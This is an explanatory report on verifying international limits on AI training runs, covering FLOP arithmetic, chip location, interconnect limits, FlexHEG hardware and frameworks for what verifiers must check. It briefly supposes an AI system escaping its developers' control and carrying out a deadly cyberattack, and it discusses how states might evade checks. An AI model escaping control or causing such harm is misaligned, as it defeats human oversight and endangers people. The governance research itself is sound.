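# Verifying Limits on AI Training, Post-Training and Deployment: How the Policy Goal Determines the Mechanism

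## Training, deployment and what verification has to show

Verifying an AI agreement means checking whether a state or company that has promised to limit its AI work is keeping that promise. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, define a verification mechanism as a process or tool that makes one party more confident that another is following the rules, usually by catching violations. The field borrows many ideas from nuclear arms control, but AI poses a less familiar problem. An agreement may ban training certain models while permitting data centres to use AI to answer customers' questions, and the two activities look a lot alike from the outside.

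### The life of a model

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a recipe for combining them with an input to get an output. Developers find good values for the weights by training the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes training as a series of stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model gets something wrong. Pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

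Post-training then adapts the resulting model. Fine-tuning is more training on a narrower body of data, such as a large set of radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, and the algorithm changes the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely. Inference is running the model after training, as when someone asks for a travel plan and the model generates one. The weights ordinarily stay fixed during inference.

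These stages overlap. Reinforcement learning includes inference, since a model has to produce an answer before the answer can be rewarded. Developers also go back and forth between post-training and testing, and they keep updating models after release. Earlier improvements came mostly from bigger pre-training runs, but since January 2025 they have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer.

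Deployment means putting a model to use, so it involves particular users and purposes as well as inference, which is the computation itself. The users may all work for the developer. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. A developer may also keep a model in-house for its entire life. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that its Mythos model was "widely used internally" late in its development. Charnock and colleagues are most concerned about the internal use of models for AI research, generating training data, and maintaining the systems that train and serve models.

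So a ban on releasing a model would leave a great deal of inference unrestricted. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a verifier who only tested public products would miss this inference entirely. A limit on deployment may also depend on who is using the model and why, which a count of chip operations doesn't show.

### One kind of arithmetic

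Pre-training, post-training and inference can share chips because they consist mostly of the same operation, multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results. To run a model, a chip pushes each token (a word or piece of a word) forward through the weights. To train one, it makes the same forward pass, compares the output with the desired one, and then works backward to find how each weight should change. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between research and development and serving its products. Some manufacturers sell chips specialised for inference, but Scher and Thiergart caution that some of these are good enough at training that a verifier can't ignore them.

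A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A "dense" model uses every parameter to process every token, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. A forward pass therefore requires about 2 FLOP per parameter per token. The backward pass requires about twice that, so training takes about 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

- Training: about 6 × parameters × training tokens
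- Running: about 2 × parameters, for each token

Training a model with 405 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Running it takes 2 × (4.05 × 10¹¹), or 8.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. The model therefore has to process about 45 trillion tokens, three times its training data, before running it has used as much compute as training it. This ratio is the same for dense models of any size.

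These estimates leave out the work of relating tokens to one another in a long text, and they should count only the active parameters in models that use only some of them at a time. They are still close enough for regulators. For a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, the training formula gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, the same figure the European Commission gives in an example reproduced in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*.

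Another of the Commission's examples can be used to convert FLOP into chips. The model in that example used 370,000 chip-hours on H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, and 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP, or roughly 4.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second for each chip. At the same pace, the 405-billion-parameter run needs about 21 million chip-hours, or 10,000 chips for twelve weeks.

### From a worry to a mechanism

Suppose two governments each fear that the other will train a model capable enough to endanger everybody. An inspector can't walk into a data centre and look for that. The governments first have to turn the worry into a goal, the goal into a rule with a number in it, and the rule into a claim about particular equipment. Here is one way to do so, ending in a mechanism that Scher and Thiergart consider promising:

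| Link in the chain | Example |
|---|---|
| Worry | A rival trains a model that threatens international security |
| Policy goal | No very large training runs |
| Precise rule | No training run above 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Checkable claim | These 128 chips took no part in such a run, because data cannot leave the group fast enough |
| Mechanism | Networking equipment caps the data rate; inspectors and cameras confirm that nobody has changed it |

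The threshold is only for illustration (the model worked out above would exceed it more than threefold). Scher and Thiergart call the group of 128 chips a pod. Its chips have fast links to one another but only a slow link to everything outside. At the pace of the Commission's example, a pod working alone would need about five years to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, so in practice it can only contribute to a violation by working with many other pods. Training across pods usually requires them to keep exchanging gradients, the computed corrections to the weights. There is about one correction per weight, so each exchange for the 405-billion-parameter model involves about 405 billion numbers. A text answer takes only a few bytes per token. Capping the speed of the outside link somewhere between what these two uses need lets the pod keep serving text but makes joint training impractically slow.

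The pod's strict cap on communication could also rule out permitted work with images or video, and it could become less effective if new training methods need less communication.

Each step can fail even when the others succeed. The cap might work and the claim might be true, but someone could still build a dangerous model with 10²⁴ FLOP and a better algorithm, or by post-training an existing model. Baker and colleagues treat this as a separate, unsolved problem. A verifier may know for certain that a run stayed under a FLOP limit without knowing whether the limit addresses the danger. Scher and Thiergart, who organise their mechanisms by three policy goals, say they chose the size of training runs as one of them partly because it is tractable, since nobody yet knows how to express "dangerous development" as a rule. Even with a numerical limit, drafters have to decide, for example, whether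 later post-training counts toward the total and whether work in several buildings counts as one run.

The lower end of the chain may be easier to reuse than the upper end. Baker and colleagues list rules that look very different, including mandatory safety tests, halts to development, public disclosure and limits on military models. They argue that much of the checking is the same in every case, since verifiers have to find out which models, data and code were really used and then run the relevant tests on them. If so, many of the same checks could still be used if the policy goal changed. They make this argument only for large-scale activity, which they define as thousands of high-end chips working for several months, and much inference and post-training is smaller than that.

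### Who proves what to whom

In terms borrowed from computer security, the prover is the party trying to show that it complies, and the verifier is the party checking. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), the prover is the operator of a cluster of chips and the verifier is the auditor. Under a treaty, the prover could be a government that answers for the companies on its territory, and the verifier could be another government or an international body. Nuclear arms control has used both kinds of verifier. The United States and the Soviet Union checked each other directly, while the International Atomic Energy Agency checks on behalf of many states.

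In a two-country agreement, each government is both prover and verifier, so each wants to learn a lot about the other while revealing little about itself. The secrets each wants to protect include its model weights and training code, which Scher and Thiergart think could become as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Typically, the prover declares how its chips have been used and gives the verifier just enough access to confirm the declaration, so that lying is hard to get away with.

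Verification ends when the verifier reaches a finding, and enforcement follows. The nuclear agency reports apparent violations, chiefly to the United Nations Security Council, and leaves the response to states. For AI, Baker and colleagues mention responses ranging from sanctions and export controls to cyber or physical attack. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the subject a little differently. It separates an agreement's rules from the institution that enforces them and from the technical mechanisms, which in its scheme both verify and enforce. Some devices do both. A chip that runs only with a current licence from a regulator, for example, prevents the violation outright. A prover does not avoid a finding by locking the inspectors out, because nuclear practice allows the verifier to presume the worst.

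Scher and Thiergart assume about the hardest case for verification: a leading state, with its own experts and physical access to the chips, that spends billions of dollars on AI and possibly billions more on defeating the checks. They want mechanisms that make a violation several orders of magnitude harder for such a state, for instance by making a forbidden training run take over 100 times as long. Verification therefore can't rely on what companies currently do to save money. For example, a verifier can't count on recognising training by its pattern of power use, because a state could easily accept training 20% more slowly to make the pattern look like inference, even though no company would choose that delay.

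Epoch AI reports that OpenAI alone has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing power in 2026, so a few billion dollars for cheating would be a small part of a national programme's budget. Scher and Thiergart also assume great political will for the agreement, comparable to the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001 but worldwide. This is compatible with assuming that a government might spend billions on cheating, because a country that secretly goes ahead keeps most of the benefit while the risk of catastrophe falls on everyone. A government can therefore sincerely want the agreement and still be tempted to break it.

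Because of this assumption, when researchers in this field call a mechanism insecure, they often mean insecure against a great power. The same mechanism might serve a national regulator well. Scher and Thiergart also see some use in weaker measures, especially when several are used together.

### Why chips

Baker and colleagues consider whether verifiers could track electricity or algorithms instead of computing power. Electricity has too many other uses, and algorithms, like data, take up hardly any physical space. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* makes the case for computing power because advanced AI requires it, large amounts of it are hard to hide, it can be measured, and physical chips can be withheld in a way that ideas can't.

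AI chips are also specialised, and very few firms can make them. According to the board, one company, Taiwan's TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones. Koopmanschap and Barten add that only the Dutch firm ASML builds the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and only three firms produce the high-bandwidth memory the chips need. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 plants that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips, few enough for inspectors to follow new chips from the factory to the data centre. Ownership is fairly concentrated too. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five American companies held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

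This argument is strongest for chips that haven't been made yet. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s by the end of 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace about 15.7 million of these to a particular company. Some of the rest are attributed only to China as a whole, and some have no known owner. Once a chip's location is unknown, it is hard to find again, because from any distance it looks like other computer equipment.

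A verifier with a complete inventory of the prover's chips could work out how much arithmetic they can perform in a month, but not whether they were used to pre-train a new model, post-train an old one or answer questions.

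## The case for sorting by policy goal and starting with large training runs

Researchers have proposed many ways to find out what chips are doing. The tables in Scher and Thiergart's report have 114 entries, ranging from satellite photographs to AI systems that would inspect other AI systems. A list that long isn't much help to a negotiator, since a satellite photograph and a code inspection are useful for different things. Scher and Thiergart therefore sort the mechanisms by policy goal, asking what a suspicious government would need to check each promise.

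### Three goals and a remainder

Locating AI chips comes first because most other checks depend on it. A verifier can't establish what a state's chips are doing without knowing which chips the state has. Scher and Thiergart think governments could rule out secret, dangerous AI development if they could account for nearly all AI chips and confirm that those chips were being used for something else. They add that locating chips would be unnecessary if they someday carried hardware that securely enforced the rules wherever the chips were.

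The next goal is to show that known chips are not part of a large training run, meaning one that exceeds an agreed FLOP threshold. Scher and Thiergart write the most about this goal.

Their remaining goal concerns evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do. The verifier must be sure that the developer hasn't substituted a weaker model for the one it uses. The developer also wants to keep its weights secret, and the tester wants to keep the questions secret. Scher and Thiergart include this goal partly because evaluations were already prominent. Companies had tied some of their own decisions to test results, regulators had begun to require tests, and the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, had taken up the idea in 2024. Evaluations also measure progress in capabilities more directly than a FLOP count does. Two rivals who had agreed to go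 slowly could use them to reassure each other.

A fourth group contains mechanisms that would help with many goals, such as whistleblower protection, staff interviews and anonymous reports of AI incidents. People can testify about things that no instrument measures, such as whether a laboratory kept a loosely worded safety commitment. Scher and Thiergart also put inference monitoring in this group. To check how a state uses a model, a verifier has to know about every running copy and confirm that each has the required oversight. Their scheme has no separate policy goal for inference or post-training.

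The three goals can be combined. A limit on training runs requires somebody to locate the chips, and governments might want evaluations as well. Some mechanisms also serve more than one goal. A mutually trusted data centre, which both parties believe will run checks faithfully and leak nothing, could repeat part of a training run or test a finished model. Security cameras can confirm that nobody has carried chips out of a building and that nobody has rewired the ones inside. Sorting by goal therefore puts some mechanisms in more than one place, but it makes clear what a mechanism would have to establish in each case.

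### Find, set aside, check

Scher and Thiergart arrange the mechanisms for verifying limits on training as steps. The verifier finds the chips, sets aside those that couldn't support a large training run, and then checks that the rest are being used for something else.

A verifier can exclude chips by type, which spares people who pose very little risk, such as somebody with a personal computer. Scher and Thiergart borrow the definition of an AI chip from American export controls, which is based on a chip's total performance, its performance relative to its size, and whether the seller markets it for data centres. This definition leaves out most ordinary processors and most consumer graphics chips. A verifier could also exclude chips that can only do inference, but not all existing inference chips are limited enough to rule out training.

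Distributed training, in which separate groups of chips work on one model over slower links, can make it hard to set aside small sites as well. Scher and Thiergart describe a run that needs 100,000 chips and is split across twenty sites with 5,000 chips each. The split might make the run 30% more expensive, which a state that wanted to cheat could easily afford. They conclude that a verifier may find it hard to ignore even a site with hundreds or low thousands of AI chips.

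An operator can switch off some of the remaining chips, or fit secure hardware that reports on them or restricts them. It can also let the verifier repeat a sample of the declared work, measure the chips from outside, or read the code. A single data centre might use different methods for different racks. The operator then adds up the chip time it has explained and argues that too little is left over for a violation, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting.

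This arrangement is useful because each step leaves fewer chips for the next, so inspectors can save the most intrusive methods for chips they couldn't clear any other way.

### Affirmative and negative claims

An operator can argue in two ways that its chips took no part in a forbidden run. It can make an affirmative claim, such as "these 2,000 chips spent March training a translation model", and let the verifier confirm that the job took place. Or it can make a negative claim, that the chips could not have taken part, whatever else they were doing. Cutting power to the chips supports a negative claim, as does putting them in a pod with an interconnect limit, which makes the pod's outside link too slow for joint training.

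One problem with affirmative claims is that a chip may finish its declared job with time to spare. Scher and Thiergart give the example of recomputation. Developers often discard some of the intermediate results of training to save memory, then calculate them again later. An operator might declare a run of 10²⁵ FLOP when its chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵, and recomputation could innocently explain the difference. But another operator could keep its intermediate results in memory, claim to have recomputed them, and use the extra 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for something else. Repeating a sample of the declared job would confirm in both cases that the job took place. Two gaps of this size would add up to another run of 10²⁵ FLOP. The verifier therefore needs to know how efficiently the job could have run, as well as whether it ran.

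Scher and Thiergart think negative claims may avoid this problem. If a pod can't exchange data fast enough to join a larger run, it doesn't matter whether the operator kept complete records, or any at all.

Negative claims also have a weakness, because each one depends on an assumption about what training requires. "This site has too few chips" is a good negative claim only if training has to happen in one place. A false record of one job affects the chips that were supposed to be doing that job, whereas if somebody discovered how to train a large model over very slow links, every pod with an interconnect limit would become suspect at the same time.

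The distinction also matters if the policy goal changes. Scher and Thiergart expect partial re-running (repeating a sample of a job on trusted machines) and code inspection to remain useful even if developers start building AI in a very different way. They are less confident about inference-only chips and interconnect limits, which depend on how developers train today's language models. They also doubt that outside measurements of a chip would help a verifier learn what data or design went into a model, whereas re-running could confirm both. An affirmative claim identifies the job, so a verifier can compare it with whatever rule is in force, but verifiers need a new negative claim for each activity they want to exclude. The mechanisms that leave the fewest gaps in a limit on training may therefore be among the hardest to reuse.

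### Why start with large training runs?

Scher and Thiergart give several reasons for choosing this goal. Some are reasons for a government to want such a limit, and others are reasons for a researcher to study it.

Regulators have already used the size of a training run as a rough sign of how dangerous the resulting model might be. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews the main examples. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP have "high impact capabilities", and their developers must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required reports from developers whose training runs exceeded a compute threshold. It also covered cloud companies with clusters above 10²⁰ operations per second and fast enough networking.

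The American precedent ended in January 2025, when a new order revoked the old one about two months after Scher and Thiergart published. Ansari also points out that all these rules relied on figures from the companies themselves, and that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom all lacked an independent technical way to check them. Regulators had shown that they could write a number into law, but not that a rival state could verify it.

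Two governments that distrust each other can agree on a FLOP limit, whether high or low, without first settling what counts as dangerous development, which nobody yet knows how to define. Scher and Thiergart imagine a crisis in the late 2020s in which an AI system escapes its developers' control and carries out a cyberattack that kills hundreds of people. The United States and China would both like to slow down, but each worries that the other will race ahead. A mild limit on new training runs would slow both countries, and a strict one would stop them. Either would give them time to work on safety, even if the limit didn't track the danger very precisely.

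Pre-training is also the easiest stage to watch, since it tends to need the most computing power. If no dangerous model exists yet, somebody will first have to pre-train one, and a verifier is more likely to notice that than a small job later on.

Researchers have different reasons for starting with limits on large training runs. Scher and Thiergart like this goal because it gives them a clear way to divide up the mechanisms, and because they expect the mechanisms to be useful for many other goals. A government could accept both points and still prefer another treaty. But if the mechanisms do serve other goals, work on verifying training limits is worth doing even for people who doubt that those limits are the best policy.

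A comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten provides some evidence for it. They list the mechanisms in eight proposals, including Scher and Thiergart's. On-site inspectors and a registry of chip locations each appear in seven, limits on bandwidth or delay between chips in five, and re-running declared work in only three. The proposals overlap mostly in basic measures that would help with almost any agreement about chips, and less in methods for working out what a particular chip did. Koopmanschap and Barten considered only agreements that rely on controlling hardware, so their comparison can't show how well the same mechanisms would work for other agreements. A proposal may also include a mechanism without having shown that it works.

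### What Scher and Thiergart don't claim

Scher and Thiergart are quite open about the limits of this argument. They call their three goals examples, which they picked mainly because the goals help to show what methods exist. They also name some goals that they think would reduce risk more:

- Every project at the frontier of AI follows a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe.
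- A given data centre is doing nothing dangerous at all, whether in pre-training, post-training or inference.
- Nobody develops frontier AI until people understand its safety much better.

They say that many of their mechanisms would be relevant to these goals, but they leave the details to future work, apart from a short sketch of how to verify safety cases. Their claim of relevance was therefore mostly a prediction in 2024.

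Scher and Thiergart also expected a limit on training runs to become less adequate. They thought much of the danger would probably come from running existing models or training them further, and that better algorithms would make dangerous runs possible with less computing power. The limit could also become too strict, because developers might eventually find ways to show that some very large runs are safe.

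In an appendix, Scher and Thiergart write that the right target depends on which models already exist. If nobody has built a dangerous model, it makes sense to restrict pre-training. If capable models exist but lack a particular dangerous skill, the risk may come from fine-tuning them. If anyone can already download a dangerous model or use one online, governments may have to monitor inference. They think this last case would be much harder to govern, since people can already run small models on a laptop. Their case for starting with training runs is therefore strongest before anyone has built a dangerous model.

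### Access in place of mature technology

Many goals can be verified either by a crude method that requires a lot of access or by a more discreet one that requires years of engineering, so choosing a goal doesn't determine how intrusive the checks have to be. Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments can often make up for technology that isn't ready by granting more access, if they have the political will.

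Inspectors who can read all the code running on a set of chips can tell whether the chips are training a large model, without new hardware. A FlexHEG, a secure processor in a tamper-proof enclosure with the AI chip, might establish the same thing without showing anybody the code, but engineers first have to build one that both sides trust. There is a similar choice for locating chips. Inspectors can visit and count them, or they can work out roughly where the chips are from how quickly they respond to servers around the world. The remote method only works if a state can't extract the secret key that identifies a chip and use it to make another chip respond in its place.

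As a compromise, inspectors could read an operator's code for a short time while recording the chips' power use and network traffic. After that, they would compare new readings with the old ones and ask to see code again only if the readings changed. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who learn secrets this way could live on site and have little contact with their home country for a while. If AI is advancing quickly, the secrets may be out of date within months or a couple of years.

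Even with complete access to a model, an evaluator still has to know which tests to run and how to bring out everything the model can do, which Scher and Thiergart regard as a long-term scientific problem. Switching the chips off avoids both the intrusion and the engineering. Inspectors can confirm that the chips are off without seeing any code, but the owner loses all the work the chips would have done.

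The table below lists selected mechanisms with Scher and Thiergart's 2024 estimates of their readiness. "High" means they knew of no major technical obstacle. "Medium" means the mechanism needed some innovation, which fewer than 200 experts could probably manage in a year. The times cover both design and introduction and assume great political will. Scher and Thiergart call their assumptions very optimistic and report low confidence in most of the estimates.

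| Goal | Mechanism | Access the verifier needs | Readiness (2024 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locate chips | Count chips in person | Entry to data centres | High, under 1 year |
| Locate chips | Time chips' responses to distant servers | Remote contact with chips that have secure keys | High, 2–4 years |
| No large training run | Switch off the data centre | Power readings; no code | High, under 1 year |
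| No large training run | Interconnect limits in networking equipment | Inspections and cameras; no code | High, 1–2 years |
| No large training run | Compare power and traffic with known patterns | Temporary view of code, then sensors | High, under 2 years |
| No large training run | Inspectors read code | Extensive view of code | Medium, 1–2 years |
| No large training run | Partial re-running | Full record of the job, inside a mutually trusted data centre | Medium, 1–5 years |
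| No large training run | FlexHEG | Physical access if inspectors add it to existing chips | Medium, 2–5 years |
| Authentic evaluation | Match the tested and deployed models inside a sealed-off part of the chip | Approved code runs on the model; the weights stay hidden | Medium, 1–4 years |
| Many goals | Whistleblower programmes and interviews | Safe contact with staff | High, under 1 year |
| Many goals | Keep weights in a few known data centres | Continuous checks on security | Medium, 1–5 years |

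Governments that needed an agreement at short notice would have to rely mostly on inspectors, cameras and interviews. Interconnect limits stand out because they could provide a fairly quick check on training without exposing code, although inspectors would still need access to the building. Reading code gets only a "Medium" rating, even though Scher and Thiergart say it isn't particularly difficult technically. The rating may partly reflect how reluctant a government would be to allow it.

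A later assessment by Ansari reaches a similar conclusion. It rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones treaties need most are also the least mature. These include meters inside chips that count FLOP, cryptographic proofs of what a training run did, and hardware that enforces rules by itself. For meters inside chips, Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development and another 4 years before enough chips would have them, for a total of 5.5 to 8 years. Scher and Thiergart's table gives 2 to 5 years for a FlexHEG. One reason for the difference is that Scher and Thiergart hope to add secure processors to existing chips rather than wait for new chips to replace them. Ansari's ratings come from published work, some of which Scher and Thiergart also used, so they are only partly an independent check.

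### The 2026 summary

Scher and Thiergart wrote their 2024 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. In March 2026 the institute published an informal version, MIRI's *Summary*, which has the same three goals and still describes them as illustrative. The *Summary* calls training compute a "useful, though imperfect, proxy" for capabilities, whereas the 2024 report more often referred to risk or danger. The *Summary*'s claim is more modest, since a model can be very capable without being especially dangerous.

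MIRI adds that the market for inference chips has grown since 2024, with products such as Sohu and Groq's chips. It expects these to be inefficient at pre-training, if they work for it at all, but thinks a determined state might use them anyway. A verifier could ignore inference chips only if their designers had deliberately made them unable to train. MIRI also says that AI capabilities were still outpacing evaluations in 2026. It thinks evaluations might catch up if an agreement slowed progress at the frontier, in which case a limit on training would also help with the evaluation goal.

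In 2024, safety cases were part of a more ambitious goal. In the summary, they are one of several other mechanisms, as a possible requirement for deploying AI. MIRI still thinks many goals may require governments to monitor every copy of a deployed model, and that this may be possible if developers can keep the weights secure in a few data centres. The summary doesn't discuss post-training, perhaps only because it is short, even though developers were by then getting a growing share of their improvements from it.

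## The case for sorting by what must be checked or by the access required

Scher and Thiergart's scheme works best when governments already know what they want to restrict. If they don't know, or if they change their minds after a few years, equipment designed for a limit on training may be unsuitable. Baker and colleagues, who argue that most rules need much the same checks, therefore start from what a verifier has to find out.

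### Four things to establish

The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether a state's declarations are correct and whether they are complete. Baker and colleagues adapt this to AI by splitting each check in two, which gives them four subgoals:

| Subgoal | What the verifier has to establish | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | The prover's declarations are accurate | A state declares that some chips served a chatbot when they really trained a model |
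| 1B | The declared work meets the rule | A company honestly declares training data that contains prohibited biological sequences |
| 2A | The declared chips did nothing else on a large scale | A known data centre runs a second job that nobody declared |
| 2B | There are no large hidden groups of chips | A state builds a secret data centre |

If all four claims are true, the prover can't have broken the rule on a large scale. Baker and colleagues chose the subgoals so that this follows logically, which is an advantage over a list of mechanisms. A negotiator can match the proposed checks to the subgoals and see whether any subgoal has none. For example, a treaty might provide excellent tests of every declared model but no way to detect an undeclared second job.

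Checking declared work against the rule "no training run above 10²⁵ FLOP" (1B) is easy. For a dense model, the verifier estimates the FLOP from the declared numbers of parameters and training tokens and compares the total with the limit. Almost all the difficulty is in making sure that the declarations are accurate and complete.

If governments replaced the limit with a ban on certain biological data, the verifier would search the training data instead of doing this sum, but it would still have to establish the same things about the declarations. Requiring every model to pass a safety test would make 1B much harder, since current tests are unreliable, but would also leave most of the other work unchanged. So governments could start building much of the system before agreeing on a rule.

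This argument holds only for large-scale activity. Baker and colleagues say their methods should be able to verify a rule about 90% of a frontier model's training data, but not necessarily a rule about all of it, because someone could break the stricter rule with little computing power.

The 10²⁵ FLOP limit is itself close to the boundary. At the pace of the European Commission's example, 2,000 H100s would take about four months to reach it, which barely counts as "thousands" of chips working for several months. If the limit were ten times lower, the verifier would need to notice 200 chips, so the search for hidden chips would change as well as the test.

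### What a narrower rule can leave out

Baker and colleagues designed the subgoals for broad rules that cover both development and deployment. In an appendix, they work out which subgoals a verifier could skip or simplify under a narrower rule. The table applies their reasoning to three rules.

| Rule | Accurate declarations (1A) | Compliant work (1B) | No secret use of declared chips (2A) | No hidden chips (2B) |
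|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody may own more than a set amount of computing power | Skip | Skip | Skip | Needed |
| A company must run the model it promised its customers | Needed | Skip | Skip | Skip |
| No training run above 10²⁵ FLOP | Training jobs only | Training jobs only | Undeclared training only | Needed |

Under an ownership cap, the verifier only has to check that the owner has declared all its chips, because it doesn't matter what they are doing. To verify the promise to customers, it only has to confirm that a particular job ran as described. The company may use its other chips however it likes.

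The training limit falls in between. A verifier needn't know exactly what a chip is doing if it can confirm that the chip isn't training a model. Baker and colleagues suggest confirming this by having a cloud company classify jobs from measurements such as power use, or by having operators lock chips into fixed sets that are impractical for training. Pods with interconnect limits are based on the second idea.

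The first suggestion is weak by their own account, since they consider classification too coarse to complete any of the subgoals by itself. They also note that developers may increasingly run models to generate training data, which makes the line between training and inference less useful. Much of the saving therefore depends on the fixed sets.

Interconnect limits are a point in favour of sorting by policy goal. Such a limit is attractive when a rule concerns only training, because inspectors can leave the rest of the prover's work alone. Someone who began with the four subgoals might design a system that examines everything and never notice that a narrower one would be enough. But the narrower system might be of little use if governments later wanted to restrict something else, so the better approach depends partly on how long the first rule is likely to last.

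Baker and colleagues suggest that the simplification they describe for a limit on development also applies, in reverse, to a limit on deployment. They give this only one sentence and don't work it out in detail.

### The weakest subgoal

A prover who wants to cheat only has to defeat one of the subgoals. Suppose a verifier has the following chances of catching a violation (the numbers are invented):

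- 90% if the prover makes a false declaration (1A)
- 80% if the declared work breaks the rule (1B)
- 95% if declared chips do secret work (2A)
- 40% if the prover uses hidden chips (2B)

The average chance of detection is about 76%, but a sensible cheater would use hidden chips and have a 60% chance of getting away with it. Baker and colleagues therefore treat the whole system as only about as good as its weakest subgoal. If the verifier spent heavily to raise the 95% to 99%, the cheater's chances would not change. Raising the 40% to 85% would increase the overall chance of detection to 80%, because the cheater's best option would then be to declare the forbidden work and hope that nobody noticed.

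Using several methods for the same subgoal can make success more likely. If a second method had a 50% chance of finding the hidden chips, independently of the first, the chance of detection would rise from 40% to 70%.

The weakest subgoal can also change with the rule. The 80% figure for subgoal 1B should be much higher under a FLOP limit, because the test is a simple calculation, but it could easily be the lowest of the four under a rule against dangerous capabilities.

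Baker and colleagues note that a hidden data centre might be so expensive that the cheat would accept a greater risk of detection elsewhere. They add that the cheat could split the violation between hidden chips and unexplained time on declared ones. They suggest leaving a margin for this, for instance by halving the threshold for each part of the search. Under the 10²⁵ limit, the verifier would look for 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP on hidden chips and 5 × 10²⁴ on declared ones.

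Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification: security features inside AI chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors that measure things like power, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. A complete layer would cover all four subgoals, so a failure in one layer wouldn't leave a gap.

The layers can also reinforce each other. A state that tampers with its chips needs people who know how to do it, and any of them might reveal the tampering. Baker and colleagues counted 287 people on OpenAI's list of GPT-4 contributors, excluding Microsoft's staff. They expect the risk of exposure by insiders to fall as AI takes over more engineering work, although data centres may still need people to build and maintain them.

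### FlexHEG: install the hardware first, choose the rule later

If most rules need the same checks, governments could install checking equipment in advance and decide later what it should enforce. FlexHEG is a proposal for such equipment. Ansari describes a version by James Petrie and colleagues, in which a secure processor enclosed with the AI chip monitors every instruction and piece of data that goes in or out. It could count FLOP without counting the same work twice, record fingerprints of the training data, and help show that certain operations didn't take place. Governments that had installed it to enforce a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP could later lower the limit or add conditions on deployment without replacing the device.

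Baker and colleagues group the more recent version of the proposal with network taps. Earlier versions put more emphasis on locked servers that would block forbidden work. Such servers would help with hidden chips, since a state would gain little from hiding a server that still blocked that work.

The first problem is physical security. The owner has the device in its own building and can attack it for years. In Petrie and colleagues' design, the device responds to a break-in by erasing its secrets or permanently blowing tiny fuses, but they say reaching a high standard of protection "could take several years". Baker and colleagues note that in 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification.

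Each side also has to trust the device. A processor that sees everything an AI chip does would be a good place to hide spying equipment, so Petrie and colleagues recommend published, open-source designs. Baker and colleagues add that the prover could scan the devices and take apart a random sample, while the verifier would want to be sure nobody had altered them on the way to the data centre. They also point out that the strongest network taps would require manufacturers to redesign equipment that is proprietary or comes in the same package as the AI chip.

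Ansari notes that putting enforcement in one processor makes it easier to protect but creates a single point of failure, and that nobody has published an estimate of how much routing all the chip's traffic through that processor would slow the chip.

Anyone who could change the rules alone might be able to shut down a rival's AI industry. Petrie and colleagues suggest that operating licences should need the approval of all, or a majority, of a chosen group of governments. If all of them have to agree, each has a veto, and the rules might stay the same for years even if engineers could update the hardware in an afternoon.

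In April 2026 Ansari still placed FlexHEGs in the category "requires R&D", meaning they are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. Petrie and colleagues are confident that "some variant of this proposal is technically feasible", but they expect early versions may have to compromise on security and on how sophisticated the rules can be. The compromise on rules matters a lot here, because a device that could only count FLOP would be useful for a training limit but would lose most of the flexibility that was the reason for building it.

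Ansari thinks the security standard could be lower than "tamper-proof". For a treaty, it may be enough if inspectors can tell that somebody has opened the device, as they do with seals and cameras in nuclear inspections. This would make the engineering easier, but inspectors would have to visit the devices, so the approach would do little about chips whose location they didn't know.

### Sorting by whose permission the verifier needs

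A government that suspects a rival of a violation may have no treaty with it and no inspectors there. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) sort ten methods for detecting unauthorised training and unauthorised data centres into three classes, by how much cooperation they require. The table applies these classes to the 10²⁵ limit.

| Whose cooperation is necessary | Methods | What they could show about the limit |
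|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | Satellite and aerial images, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence | A large undeclared data centre probably exists; an insider might report the run itself |
| The suspected country's | Inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers | How big a site is, how many chips a factory makes, what a developer's training records contain |
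| The chip manufacturers' | Location tracking and automatic reports from chips | Where the chips are, and whether one has done unauthorised work |

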